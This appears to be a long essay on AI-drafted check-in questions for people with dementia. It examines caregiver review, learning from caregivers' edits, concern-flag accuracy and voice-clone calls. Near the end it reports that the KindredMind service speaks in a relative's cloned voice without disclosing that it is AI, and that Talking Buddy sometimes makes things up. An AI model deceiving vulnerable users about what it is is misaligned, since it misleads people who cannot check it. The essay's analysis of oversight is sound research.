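The number of faulty drafts that get past a caregiver is the number of drafts times the share that are faulty times the share of faulty drafts the caregiver misses. If a caregiver reviews 18 drafts a day, close to the 17 daily reminders in the apartment, that makes 126 a week. If 5% are faulty, a caregiver who misses two thirds of those will send about four of the six faulty drafts each week.

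Both percentages are assumptions, so it is worth seeing what happens when they change:

| Share of drafts that are faulty | Faulty drafts a week | Sent if the caregiver misses a third | Sent if she misses two thirds | Sent if she misses all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 2.5 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 5% | 6.3 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 10% | 12.6 | 4.2 | 8.4 | 12.6 |

Better drafting can prevent more errors than better reviewing. If 2% of drafts are faulty, a caregiver who catches nothing sends 2.5 errors a week. If 5% are faulty and she catches a third, she sends 4.2. So a better model would reduce errors even if it made her careless. But it can't remove the faults she is there to catch, which come from information the model doesn't have, such as the washing machine having broken last night.

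The person may not see all four of the errors that are sent. If each question waits for a tap on Done, someone with the apartment's response rate would see about one of them a week. Most would be harmless, like the laundry question. The calculation counts a muddled question about brunch the same as a misleading one about the stove, though families would consider the stove question more serious.

Approving recurring questions in advance doesn't by itself reduce the number of faulty messages sent. Suppose Luis approves 18 questions on Sunday and each goes out every day for a week. On average, 0.9 of them are faulty and he misses 0.6. Each one he misses goes out seven times, so the average is still 4.2 faulty messages a week. That number falls only if he reads the 18 questions more carefully than he would have read 126. The errors are also clustered, so many weeks have none and a bad week has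 the same error seven times.

### Changing the review screen

One improvement is to show the facts behind a draft. Under "Are your car keys on the hook?", the screen could display "From the profile: she has a car", and Luis would see that the profile is out of date. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a related idea with people checking the work of an AI agent that operates a computer. A new interface showed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate.

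Faster review is useful when the reviewer has six minutes a day, but the extra confidence is worrying because accuracy didn't improve. According to the review that discussed non-specialists, explanations don't reliably reduce automation bias and can also increase trust in wrong advice. A display of facts should therefore list them without explanation. Luis can reject "She has a car" if it's wrong, while a paragraph on why the question suits his mother mostly gives him reasons to agree. Even a plain list won't help with the laundry basket question, since every fact behind it may be true.

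Asking the caregiver to write a version before seeing the draft deals with anchoring and omissions more directly. The experts who marked medical terms without suggestions found more of the difficult ones, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions slow, deliberate thinking as a possible remedy for automation bias. In the Boston study, however, the doctors had written their own replies in the first stage, and their edited versions still resembled GPT-4's. Writing first may help little if the reviewer's own version isn't on the screen when the draft appears.

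Writing 18 full questions a day would also defeat the purpose of having a model. With less effort, the caregiver could type a few words about what would show that the task was done, and these would stay above the draft. If Luis has typed "milk in fridge", he can easily see that "Are the shopping bags empty?" is the wrong question. He would need to do this only for new reminders and for risky ones, such as those about the stove.

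Highlighting uncertain details is harder to get right. A model's estimate of its own uncertainty may be wrong, but a simple rule could mark any person, place or object that appears in neither the reminder nor the profile. That rule would have marked the car in the question about the GO station. However, Luis may start to read only the highlighted words and assume the rest has been checked.

The study of respiratory failure partly supports this fear. When the researchers withheld the wrong predictions, the clinicians recovered much of their accuracy but became more likely not to treat patients who needed treatment. They may have taken the absence of a prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. The increase appeared only among clinicians who were new to AI, as most caregivers would be at first. A screen with highlights should at least include a warning that unmarked words may also be wrong.

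Shorter queues ought to help with boredom, but splitting 18 drafts into three batches of six would interrupt the caregiver more often and leave faults just as rare. Removing routine drafts from the queue is more promising. Suppose 100 of the 126 weekly drafts repeat questions whose answers the caregiver has already carefully approved, and only one of those drafts is faulty. If about five of the other 26 are faulty, or roughly one in five, she has a reason to expect errors. The physicians had about the same proportion of faulty drafts and missed two thirds of them, so removing routine drafts won't be enough without some of the other changes.

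Simpler fixes have mostly failed in visual-search experiments. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven, including adding a second searcher and forcing slower responses. Only mixing in bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and it also increased false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* takes up a related approach, which resembles putting seeded errors into a caregiver's queue. Forcing Luis to wait ten seconds before he can tap Approve probably wouldn't make him check the draft more carefully.

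The crowdworker experiment suggests making it as easy to reject a draft as to approve it, which would add almost no work for the caregiver. The screen could offer two differently constructed questions, for example one about the shopping bags and one about the fridge, with a "Neither" button of the same size. Luis would have to choose every time, but he could do so without typing. If he taps "Neither", the tablet can show the plain reminder, and he can write a better question when he gets off the bus.

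## Using the caregiver's edits to improve later drafts

When Luis changed "Are the shopping bags empty?" to "Is the milk in the fridge?", he fixed one message. If the system doesn't learn from his edit, the model may draft the question about the bags again next Tuesday, and he will have to correct it. A system that learns from edits could spare him that, but it might also learn to ask about milk every Tuesday, including the weeks when he hasn't bought any.

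The system can give the model Luis's edited question as an example, have a model describe in words what he seems to prefer, or retrain the model on his edits. These methods differ greatly in how much data they need and in how easily Luis can inspect and remove what the system has learned.

### Adding edited questions to the examples

The Toronto process uses the simplest method. When a caregiver edits or writes a question, the process adds it to the example set. The model doesn't change, and a single edit can affect the next reminder.

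With Luis's edit among its examples, a good model might learn that he asks whether things are where they should end up. For the reminder "Laundry", it could then draft "Is the laundry on the rack?" instead of asking about the basket. It could also wrongly copy his wording and ask about milk. The Toronto process appears to store only the final question, so the model wouldn't have the draft Luis rejected. Storing the draft next to the edit would make it clearer that he changed the question from the bags to the food.

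Lai and colleagues tried this method on a small scale. They took the three lowest-scoring questions from each household, rewrote them as a caregiver might, and added the rewrites to the example set. GPT-4 then drafted questions for the same reminders again, with these results on the 12-point checklist:

| Reminder | Score before and after | What the first draft asked | What the new draft asked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
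| A visitor coming tomorrow | 4, then 8 | Whether the person will put out clean towels | Whether the person is looking forward to the visit |
| Picking someone up at the GO station | 4, then 11 | Whether the car is ready | Whether the visitor is with the person now |
| Home and Garden show | 6, then 8 | Whether the television is on the right channel | Whether the person is watching the programme |
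| Leave Cambridge | 6, then 11 | Whether the person is ready to go out to an activity | Whether the person has packed a bag |
| Brunch | 7, then 11 | Whether the person laid the table | Whether the person enjoyed the meal |
| Laundry | 8, then 10 | Whether the basket is empty | Whether the clothes are clean and back in their place |

The average rose from 5.8 to 9.8. The new station question is clearly better, because it no longer assumes a car and the person can answer it by looking around. But the experiment is weak evidence that the system learns.

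One problem is that the researchers chose the worst questions. GPT-4 can write a different question each time, so a reminder that got an unusually bad draft will probably get a better one on the second try, whatever examples GPT-4 is given. This effect is called regression to the mean. The researchers could have measured it by running the same six reminders again without the new examples, but they report no such comparison.

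The researchers also tested GPT-4 on the reminders they had just corrected. Its prompt included a rewritten brunch question when it drafted the brunch question again, so it could score well by copying. New scores for the other 58 reminders would show whether it had learned anything general, but the paper doesn't give them. The researchers also made the edits themselves, and they knew what would score well on the checklist, which a real caregiver wouldn't.

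The text and the table of results also don't quite match. In the text, the new brunch question is "Is the brunch table set and ready?", which scored a perfect 12. In the table, it is "Did you enjoy your brunch?", which scored 11. The text also gives two rewrites of the laundry question, one about folded laundry and one about a running washing machine, and neither matches the one in the table. Perhaps the researchers mixed up their own rewrites with GPT-4's new drafts, or reported different runs. This hardly affects the average gain, since a 12 for brunch would only raise it to about 4.2 points.

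The bigger worry is that "Did you enjoy your brunch?" scored so well, because it assumes the meal took place. Someone who skipped it may say yes to be polite or because she doesn't remember. A yes to "Is the brunch table set and ready?" doesn't show that anyone ate either. If edits like these became examples for later drafts, the scores could keep rising while the questions became less useful as checks.

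### Turning edits into a written preference

The second method comes from research on writing assistants. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) introduced a framework called PRELUDE, in which a user repeatedly asks an assistant for a text and edits the result. PRELUDE counts the words or word pieces the user inserts, deletes or replaces in each round, and the assistant's goal is to make the total as small as possible. It assumes that the edits come from a hidden preference that can be described in a few words, such as "bullet points, brief".

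Their algorithm for finding that preference, CIPHER, works like this:

1. It compares the new task with earlier ones and retrieves the preferences stored with the most similar one, or the most similar five.
2. If it retrieved several, a language model merges them into one short description.
3. The model writes a draft with that description in its prompt.
4. The user edits the draft or leaves it alone.
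5. If the user changed little or nothing, CIPHER keeps the description it used. Otherwise, a language model compares the draft with the edited version and writes a description that explains the change.
6. CIPHER stores the description with the task, ready for the next similar one.

For Luis, this could go wrong at step 5. CIPHER prompts the model to infer the user's preferences "in terms of writing style and formatting" from the edit. For the milk edit, the model could reasonably answer "short, concrete questions", which is true but useless because the question about the bags was already short and concrete. A household system would have to prompt the model to describe how the edit changed what the question checks. The model might then write "Ask whether the food is where it belongs", which Luis could read and agree with. If it wrote "Ask about milk", he could see the mistake and delete it.

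The tolerance in step 5 should be zero for six-word questions. If Luis changes "Is the stove knob at on?" to "Is the stove knob at off?", he has replaced only one word, and a system that ignores very small edits would keep the old lesson.

In Step 1, a search for similar reminders would probably connect "Groceries" with "Meal Prep", but Luis's lesson applies just as well to "Laundry". In the email test, only about a quarter of the earlier tasks that CIPHER retrieved were the same type of email as the new one, which is about what random selection would give with four types.

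Over 200 rounds with GPT-4 playing the user, CIPHER nevertheless reduced editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails compared with an assistant that learned nothing. Putting the five most relevant past edits straight into the prompt, which is closer to the Toronto method, reduced editing by about 20% for summaries and hardly at all for emails. Applying one general preference to every summary was worse than learning nothing, because a style that suited one kind of document harmed the others.

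But the simulated user had a fixed style for each kind of document and never got tired. In a small check with people, seven evaluators preferred CIPHER's summaries to those based on stored edits in 11 of 15 pairs. They were judging finished texts, and nobody measured whether the system learned from their own edits.

Gröner and Chiou (2026) did measure that in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*. They built simplified versions of both methods and tested them first on a simulated user and then on 30 people, who each revised ten summaries. With the simulated user, both methods beat the version without learning after a single edit. With people, stored edits produced no significant improvement. Written preferences seemed to help, but all eight people in that group had mostly just cut sentences, and the researchers suspected fatigue.

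One written preference correctly stated that the user had shortened the summary a lot, but later summaries didn't get shorter because the preference didn't include the length of either version. The study can't show that learning from edits fails, because it was small, excluded 34 of the 64 people who finished (many for rushing), and used simplified methods that left out the search for similar tasks. Still, caregivers are probably more like these participants than like GPT-4, which rewrote far more than people did and so gave the system more to learn from.

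### Fine-tuning the model on edits

Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it writes, so the lesson no longer has to be in the prompt. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, describe three ways to get a training signal from the same edit:

- **Use the edited text as the right answer.** Training makes "Is the milk in the fridge?" more likely when the prompt resembles the one for Luis's mother.
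- **Prefer the edit to the draft.** Training makes the milk question more likely relative to the question about the bags, without treating it as perfect.
- **Treat the amount of editing as a cost.** Luis's edit changes five words, so the draft gets a penalty of five. By this measure, changing "on" to "off" in the stove question costs only one, although it matters more.

The researchers tested the first two, separately and combined, on the same kinds of writing tasks as Gao and colleagues. They used 20,000 simulated examples for summaries and 10,000 for emails. At 17 drafts a day, the wife in the *Remindful* apartment would need about 19 months to produce 10,000 examples, or almost 14 years if she reviewed only two new drafts a day. Fewer examples might be enough for short questions, but one household is still unlikely to supply enough before the person's needs have changed.

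A company would therefore have to pool edits from many homes. The model could learn from them that people find questions about visible things easier to answer, but it could not learn where a particular family keeps the laundry. Pooling also sends private corrections outside the home, so it needs separate consent. Gao and colleagues advise asking users' permission before a system learns from their edits, and letting them withdraw it at any time.

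How thoroughly people edit also matters. Training on the edited text reduced later editing by 43% when the simulated user fixed every fault in a summary, but by less than 2% when the user fixed only some of the faults each time. Caregivers editing on a bus will often fix only some. Training the model to prefer the edit worked better with partial edits, reducing later editing by about 12%, but it made summaries worse when the edits were thorough. Combining the two methods worked much better than either alone for summaries, though not consistently for emails. No people took part in any of these tests.

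### Inspecting and undoing what the system learned

For a single household, the practical differences are large:

| Method | Data it needs | What the caregiver can inspect | How the caregiver can undo it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edited questions as examples | One edit | The stored questions | Delete the question |
| Written preferences | One edit, though several make the description more reliable | A short description of each preference | Correct or delete the description |
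| Fine-tuning | 10,000 or more examples in the tests above | Only the drafts that result | Ask the company to restore an older model or retrain without the edit |

Restoring an older model also removes everything useful it has learned since, so Luis has no practical way to undo one bad edit after fine-tuning. With the other two methods he can press "Delete", but that may not be enough.

Suppose the system stored the preference "Ask about milk" and used it for a month before Luis noticed. By then it may also have stored several questions about milk that the preference produced. If he deletes only the preference, a model that reads those questions could infer it again. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) calls this error reproduction. The paper reports links between earlier and later rules in AI agents that are consistent with error reproduction, but it doesn't prove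 that the earlier rules caused the later ones. CIPHER could have the same problem because it merges older preferences into new entries, which remain when someone deletes the originals.

The app can partly fix this by recording which examples and preferences were in the prompt for each draft. When Luis deletes an example or preference, the app can list the stored questions the deleted item may have influenced, and he can delete those too.

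Wang and colleagues tested a more radical remedy, storing no rules at all, with agents that performed simulated tasks such as shopping online. In seven of nine settings, agents that stored rules inferred from experience did worse than agents that stored records of what had happened. Agents did best when they kept the records, worked out fresh guidance for most new tasks and then discarded that guidance, completing 59.9% of tasks on average. Agents that used only stored records completed 53.5%, and those that used only stored rules completed 49.0%.

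This seems to contradict Gao and colleagues, who found that written preferences worked better than stored edits. The results may differ because the rules were about different things. A preference for bullet points keeps applying, but a rule about how to do a task, such as "Ask about milk", may depend on conditions that change. A household system could therefore keep Luis's edits with their dates and reminders, and have the model infer what they imply for each new draft. He could not correct a preference in advance, but the app could show the relevant edits beneath each draft.

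### What an edit leaves unsaid

All three methods depend on a guess about why the caregiver changed the text. Luis may be correcting a fact, as when he changes "Are your car keys on the hook?" to "Are your house keys on the hook?" because he has sold the car. The sale of the car belongs in the context profile, since using the edited question as an example would only teach the model to ask about house keys.

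An edit may also be right for only one day. Suppose the washing machine breaks, and the caregiver changes the next morning's message to "No washing today. Tom is coming to fix the machine." If the system stores this as a good answer to "Laundry", the model could repeat the message next week, and the person might wait in all morning for Tom.

Some edits only reflect the caregiver's taste. Luis might change "Is your juice glass empty?" to "Juice all gone?" because that is how he talks to his children, and his mother might find it insulting. Other edits make the question worse. He could replace "Is the stove knob at off?" with "Is the pan in the sink?" because the new question sounds less like an inspection, and the system would learn to ask about the pan. Some of the physicians also edited a faulty draft but left the error in.

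In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) examined 30,000 patient visits for which an AI product had drafted a note from the recorded conversation and a clinician had edited it. They estimate that more than 45% of the notes contained at least one edit that the model's input didn't support, which matters when the edits are used for fine-tuning. The estimate is rough. An automatic tagger flagged 57% of the notes, and one of the researchers checked 20 of those and confirmed 80%.

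These edits may have been correct, but even a correct edit can be a bad training example. A clinician might have added a test result that nobody mentioned during the recorded visit. A model trained to produce the edited note from the recording learns to add test results that aren't in its input.

The researchers demonstrated this with hospital summaries, using edits that a language model had constructed from clinicians' real summaries. After training on all the edits, the model wrote summaries that were more like the clinicians' but contained more unsupported content. Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten hospital stays and judged the original model's better supported in eight. When the researchers removed unsupported edits before training, the trained model did as well as the original or better in nine of the ten.

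It was harder for the software to distinguish generally useful edits from those that reflected one clinician's preference. It agreed with experts on only 52% of edits, and the experts were unanimous on 64%.

Clinical notes are much longer than household questions, and clinicians have professional standards for what belongs in them. Unsupported edits could easily be a bigger problem at home, though, because much of the reason for asking a caregiver is to get information the model lacks. Discarding these edits, as the filter does, would also waste that information. For example, the profile doesn't show that Luis has sold the car, and the right response is to update it.

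Training on past edits also won't give a model new facts. *Edit Recommendation* (Kikuta, 2026) used real ChatGPT conversations to test whether models could predict the next change a user would ask for. The best model's five guesses included the actual request 57% of the time when the request added no new information, but only 18% of the time when it did. In one conversation, for example, the user wanted an email to mention a regular Monday meeting that hadn't come up before. Similarly, a model may predict that Luis wants a shorter question but will rarely guess that he bought milk this week.

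### Storing unread approvals as good examples

The Toronto process learns only from questions that caregivers edit or write. There are far more approved drafts, so a company might be tempted to learn from them too. CIPHER in effect does this, because it keeps the preference it used for a text whenever the user leaves that text unchanged. Misra and colleagues call an unchanged text an "empty edit" and give it a score of zero, the best possible.

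That makes sense if the user read the text. Gröner and Chiou point out that a person might leave a text unchanged because it was good or because they made little effort. Even the physicians, who had agreed to review messages for a study, sent many faulty drafts unedited.

The caregiver in the earlier calculation approved about four faulty drafts a week and caught two. If the system stores every approved draft as a good example, about 34 of its nearly 1,000 examples will be faulty after eight weeks.

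Even a 3% share can cause harm, because a system that retrieves examples for similar reminders won't draw them at random. If Luis approved "Is the laundry basket empty?" without reading it, the system will retrieve that question whenever the reminder is "Laundry". Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* that when a new task closely resembled a stored one, agents tended to produce a very similar output, including any errors.

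They also compared different rules for what to store, starting each time from a small set of examples:

| Success rate | Health-record questions | Driving | Detecting network attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the original examples only | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Store every output | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Store what an automatic check accepts | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Store only outputs that match the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

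Storing everything was worse than learning nothing in two of the three tasks and made no real difference in the third. Careful selection worked best in all three. The harm from storing everything would probably build up more slowly in a household, because these agents got most of the health-record questions wrong, while nearly all household drafts may be fine. But the strictest selection rule relied on known correct answers, and a household has none for questions such as whether Luis should have asked about the bags.

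Unread approvals can also make the system look better than it is. After the system stores "Are the shopping bags empty?" as an example, the model drafts "Is the laundry basket empty?" and "Is the lunch box empty?" Luis approves these quickly because they look familiar, and they become examples too. The share of drafts he approves without editing goes up, and a company could mistake this for proof that the model has learned what he wants.

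It would be safer to treat an approval as permission to send that question, and to reuse it if Luis agrees. The question should go into the example set only if he separately marks it as a good one to imitate. He would mark few questions this way, but the Toronto method needs only a few examples.

### Asking for a reason with one tap

Since software has trouble working out the reason for an edit, the app could ask. After Luis saves a change, it could show four buttons:

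| Button | What the system does |
| --- | --- |
| "Just for today" | Uses the edit once and learns nothing from it |
| "Wrong fact" | Asks for the correct fact and updates the context profile |
| "Better wording" | Saves a wording preference, which his mother can accept or reject |
| "Better check" | Adds the draft and the edit to the example set |

If Luis doesn't tap any of them, the system should treat the edit as "Just for today". He may have to repeat a useful edit next week, but that is better than letting a bad lesson spread to drafts he doesn't read carefully. Busy people may tap whatever is at the top, so "Just for today" should also come first.

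Some edits have two reasons. "Is the milk in the fridge?" is a better check, but it also depends on what Luis bought this week. He would probably tap "Better check", so the model might mention milk next Tuesday. Highlighting details that are in neither the reminder nor the profile would help here too, because Luis would see "milk" highlighted and change it to "chicken".

Nobody seems to have tested such buttons with caregivers. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) offers indirect support. It reports that when chatbots revised an answer, a larger share of their improvements were substantive rather than stylistic if they had the user's feedback. Those users had explained in words what was wrong, which conveys much more than a single tap.

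The buttons would also add to the caregiver's work. Lai and colleagues ask whether their process relieves caregivers or just moves the effort into training and monitoring the system, and they expect it could increase the workload at first. Two edits a day would mean two more taps, which is tolerable if the taps prevent repeated corrections. If they haven't done so after a few weeks, the app should stop showing the buttons.

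The reason a caregiver gives for an edit can't reveal a mistake that the caregiver doesn't know about. If Luis thinks the pan in the sink shows that the stove is off, he will tap "Better check" in good faith. For questions about the stove and other dangerous things, the system should use an edit as an example only after a second person, such as his sister, has agreed with it.

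## Checking the steps that run without approval

Software handles most of what happens after Luis approves "Is the milk in the fridge?", and he sees none of those steps when he taps Approve. In the Toronto process, GPT-4 writes the multiple-choice answers, the system accepts spoken replies and can send a question again, and GPT-4 rates the person's answer. A finished product would probably also reply to the person and summarise the day for the caregiver.

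### Six automatic steps

| Step | Example of a harmful error | Most practical check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer choices | The model offers "3", "4" and "5" when six pills are left, so the person picks the nearest number | Approve the choices with the question |
| Speech recognition | "It's not off" becomes "It's off" | Fixed rules for risky topics, and an audit against recordings if the family keeps them |
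| Repeat prompts | The person takes a pill without tapping Done, sees the reminder again and takes another | A fixed limit, with no repeats for medicines |
| Reply to the answer | "Well done, the stove is off" follows a mistaken yes | Approve a few standard replies |
| Concern flag | A serious problem gets a low rating, so nobody phones | A minimum level that the caregiver sets, and an audit |
| Summary | "Stove off" appears when the person only said that it was | A fixed format that quotes the answer, and an audit |

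Answer choices are the easiest step to bring back under the caregiver's control, because the model can write them along with the question. Luis should check that one of the choices is "I don't know". Without it, his mother has to guess, and "yes" is the guess most likely to stop the tablet from prompting her.

Replies and repeats hardly need a model. The fixed reply "Thank you. Luis will see your answer" suits anything she says. Luis could set the tablet to repeat a message once, after ten minutes, and then stop.

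Nobody can approve speech recognition in advance, because nobody knows what the person will say. Even telling when she has finished speaking is difficult. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (Viranda, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes ARC, an experimental voice agent for older adults. ARC waits for three seconds of silence before treating an answer as finished, to allow for slower speech and longer pauses. But one participant with mild cognitive impairment in the study by Walker and colleagues took 12 seconds to reply. If she had said "Well" and then paused that long, a system with ARC's setting would have treated "Well" as her whole answer. For questions about the stove, the tablet could show a spoken answer as text and ask the person to confirm it with a tap, although she might confirm a wrong transcript.

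Recordings would let Luis check what his mother said, but keeping them would reduce her privacy. ARC doesn't store the audio, but it does store a model-written summary of each session and adds it to the prompt for later sessions, so a mistake in one summary could also affect the next conversation.

### The concern-flag experiment

The concern flag matters most of the six because it determines whether the caregiver hears about a problem in time. Lai and colleagues tested it in their simulation. GPT-4 wrote three answers to each of the 64 follow-up questions: one saying the task was done, one saying it wasn't, and one ambiguous. GPT-4 then rated these 192 answers as low, medium or high concern. It got three wrong when the prompt included household details and five wrong when it didn't.

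That is an accuracy of about 98% with the details and 97% without them. A difference of two answers is too small to show that the details helped. The two runs probably also used different answers, since GPT-4 wrote answers for each question and the questions changed when it had the details.

The paper describes six of the eight errors:

| Reminder | Invented answer | Household details | GPT-4's flag | Correct flag |
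| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Home and Garden show | "I forgot to check it." | No | Medium | Low |
| Book a pedicure | "No, I haven't booked it yet." | No | Low | Medium |
| Brunch | "I wasn't hungry." | No | Low | Medium |
| Water flowers | "No, they are dry." | No | High | Medium |
| Call radiology | "No, I haven't dialed yet." | Yes | Medium | High |
| Quiet time on balcony | "No, I'm not settled yet." | Yes | Medium | Low |

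GPT-4 rated three of these answers too high and three too low, but some of the flags the researchers treated as correct are debatable. Their guide gives forgetting to water plants as an example of low concern, yet they marked the dry flowers as medium. They marked the balcony answer as low, but the two caregivers who helped design the process thought it could be medium or high, depending on the caregiver's experience. The accuracy figure therefore partly measures GPT-4's agreement with the researchers' opinions about urgency, which they acknowledge were subjective.

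### Why the invented answers were easy to rate

GPT-4 wrote each answer to fit a label, so most of the published examples respond directly to the question. "No, I haven't dialed yet" is easy to interpret, but a real person might say "My sister does that" or "What number?", or talk about something else. Someone with memory loss is also very likely to say "I don't remember", an answer that Lai and colleagues report GPT-4 struggled with and might rate at any of the three levels.

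A third of the answers (64 of 192) said the task was done. The researchers' rules rate any such answer as low concern, so GPT-4 could rate those 64 correctly just by recognising that the answer was yes.

The bigger problem is that the tasks in the answers, such as eating brunch and watering the flowers, weren't real, so an answer labelled "complete" couldn't be false. Caregivers worry that the person will say yes when the task isn't done, and the experiment couldn't test that. It also left out medication, where a false yes could do serious harm.

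*AI-CONECT* (Hong, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) also used simulated people. It tested a conversation chatbot on "virtual users", AI replicas of people with and without mild cognitive impairment who had taken part in an earlier trial. Better prompts raised the virtual users' share of the words from about 24% to 49%. Replicas of real participants are probably more realistic than answers written to fit a label, but the result shows only that the replicas talked more, and real people might not.

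### The call to radiology

One reminder was to call radiology and get on the cancellation list, which usually lets a patient have an earlier appointment if someone else cancels. In the invented answer, the person hadn't called yet. GPT-4 rated this as medium concern, but the researchers thought it should have been high.

GPT-4's rating is defensible. The researchers' guide counts a missed doctor's appointment as medium if the person can reschedule it, and this person could presumably call radiology the next day. Medium seems right if the scan is a routine check on an old knee injury, but if a doctor ordered it to look for a tumour, someone else could get an earlier appointment while the person is off the list. The reminder doesn't mention the reason for the scan. GPT-4 had household details when it made this error, but the paper doesn't indicate whether they included the reason.

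The harm also depends on what the app does with a medium flag. The researchers define medium as something that someone should follow up on but that isn't urgent. An app might therefore send high flags to Luis's phone immediately and save medium ones for an evening report. He would then read about the call after the radiology department had closed. The wife in the *Remindful* apartment, who had no time for reports, might not have read about it at all.

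Overall accuracy doesn't show this difference because it counts every wrong flag equally. The radiology error and the balcony error each lower the score by half a percentage point, even though the balcony error would take up perhaps a minute of a caregiver's time. Two systems could both be 98% accurate if one made only balcony errors and the other only radiology errors, but families would not think them equally safe.

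The share of high-concern answers that GPT-4 rated as high would be a more useful figure, but the paper doesn't give the number of answers that deserved a high rating. Missing one would be an error rate of 5% if there were 20 such answers and 20% if there were five. Lai and colleagues write that GPT-4 consistently flagged high-risk tasks correctly, such as safety-critical reminders. That fits their list of errors only if the radiology call doesn't count as high-risk.

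A fixed rule could have prevented the error. The Toronto process stores a priority for each reminder, but GPT-4 treats it as only one factor in its judgement. Luis could instead mark the radiology call as urgent, and the app would then alert him if the answer was anything other than a clear yes or if there was no answer. The model could raise the concern level but never lower it below his setting. This would cause some unnecessary alerts, so the setting is best kept for a few reminders. But Luis can understand and approve the rule in advance, whereas he can't predict how a model will weigh each answer.

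### How a good question can hide an unfinished task

Luis's rule wouldn't catch a false yes. Suppose he has approved "Is the stove knob at off?" and marked it urgent. His mother heats soup at noon and sits down to watch television. The tablet reminds her to turn off the stove. She believes she already has, so she taps Done, and the question appears.

She could answer it by going to the kitchen and looking, but she taps Yes from her chair. The burner is still on.

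GPT-4 now has a reminder about the stove and a clear yes in reply. Under the researchers' rules, the danger of the task matters only if the answer is unclear, unusual or shows that the task isn't done. A clear yes is none of these, so the flag is low. Luis's rule makes an exception for a clear yes, so he gets no alert. The app adds "Stove confirmed off" to the day's summary. Luis used to phone at lunchtime and ask her to go and check, but he stopped because the tablet now asks her.

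Luis approved a good question, and every automatic step worked as designed. The Toronto experiment would have counted the low flag as correct, because a yes in that test always meant the task was done. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes like the one about radiology, but it can't tell from the word alone whether a yes is true.

Luis needs some evidence besides her answer. He could keep phoning about the stove, or install a device that shuts it off automatically. The app could also use more careful wording in its summary, such as "She answered yes at 12:40," to remind him that he has only her word for it.

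### Live calls in a relative's voice

Luis can at least approve the wording of a question his mother sees on the tablet, but he can't approve each reply when an AI system holds a conversation with her. ARC's sessions averaged about 19 turns in six minutes, and a caregiver who was free to approve every reply could take the call instead.

Some families already use AI for such calls. Branding in Asia's *‘A.I.ways Call’ Uses AI to Keep Dementia Patients Connected via Family Voices* describes a South Korean service from the agency Daehong and Bobath Memorial Hospital. It is for people with early-stage dementia who repeatedly phone their relatives out of anxiety. The service learns the caregiver's voice and usual topics, talks to the person, and sends the caregiver a summary after each conversation. It also tells the person that they are speaking with AI.

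Researchers at Ewha Womans University ran a pilot in which expressions of anxiety and distress fell by about 70%. The article reports this as part of the campaign's launch and doesn't mention the number of participants or a comparison group, so it is weak evidence of how well the service works. One participant said, "I feel reassured because you're here." If she said this to the AI, she may have forgotten the notice or never understood it.

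KindredMind, a similar Canadian service, is easier to examine because its co-founder, Kirstin Thomas, explained it in detail in *The Calls You Can't Answer* (UsAgainstAlzheimer's, 2026). Thomas once left her daughter's dance performance to answer a call from her mother, who has dementia. She later built a service that could take such calls in a clone of Thomas's voice. Unlike the South Korean service, it doesn't tell her mother that the voice is AI. Thomas argues that her mother couldn't understand or remember the explanation, and that the aim is to make her less afraid.

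An unreviewed phone call can go wrong in ways that a question on a tablet can't. Talking Buddy, a South Korean service from Naver Cloud, makes two-to-five-minute calls to tens of thousands of older people who live alone. According to The Star's *‘They said AI saved me’* (2026), it sometimes cuts people off mid-sentence or makes things up. The headline quotes Chung, a 77-year-old user whose doctors said that arriving any later could have meant serious trouble. An imperfect conversation may be much better than none for someone with no one else to call.

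### What a caregiver can approve before a call

A caregiver can approve the facts the system may use, the topics, the limits and the voice.

**Facts** work much like the context profile. During KindredMind's eight-minute set-up, the caregiver answers questions that give the system basic information while it records their voice to clone it. Thomas can add news at any time, for example that Caden is camping with his girlfriend, so the system can answer when her mother asks about the children. That news would be wrong as soon as Caden came home, so each piece of news should have an end date.

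Approving a fact doesn't guarantee that the system will use it. Viranda and colleagues gave ARC a profile of each participant and summaries of earlier sessions. In 473 sessions with 80 older adults, ARC's replies closely reflected the session's general subject but made only modest use of details about the participant.

**Topics** are harder to enforce. ARC had a goal and required steps for each session, and it failed mainly by skipping steps rather than by wandering off the subject. Its participants weren't selected for cognitive impairment, though, and people with impairment might change the subject more often. *Designing and Evaluating a Conversational Agent for Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* (2025) describes a voice agent that interviewed people with cognitive impairment to help diagnose dementia. It reports that prompting the agent in sequence made the conversation more natural,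 but the agent covered the symptoms less reliably than when it had the full script. If Luis needs to know whether his mother has eaten, an approved question on the tablet is more dependable than a friendly call that might not include it.

**Limits** cover what the system must avoid and when it must contact the caregiver. KindredMind doesn't correct false beliefs. If Thomas's mother asks for her own mother, who died about 30 years ago, the system may ask for a fond memory of her instead of telling Thomas's mother about the death again. Luis might add that the system must never promise a visit that isn't in his calendar, because his mother would expect him if she heard "I'll come on Sunday" in his voice.

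KindredMind also listens for distress words such as "fallen", "hit" and "fire", and the caregiver can add others. When the person says one, the caregiver immediately gets a text message and a phone call. Luis can read and approve a list like this, which makes it more predictable than a concern flag. But it depends on speech recognition, and it can miss an emergency described in other words. "There's smoke in the kitchen" contains none of those three words, so Luis should add "smoke". A remark about a fire on the television news could set off a false alarm, but that is a minor drawback.

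**The voice** is a separate decision. KindredMind offers an assistant's voice to families who don't want a clone, and Thomas thinks the assistant's voice could suit people with mild impairment. The assistant can truthfully say that the caregiver is in a meeting and will call back in an hour, which a clone speaking as the caregiver can't say without revealing that it is a clone.

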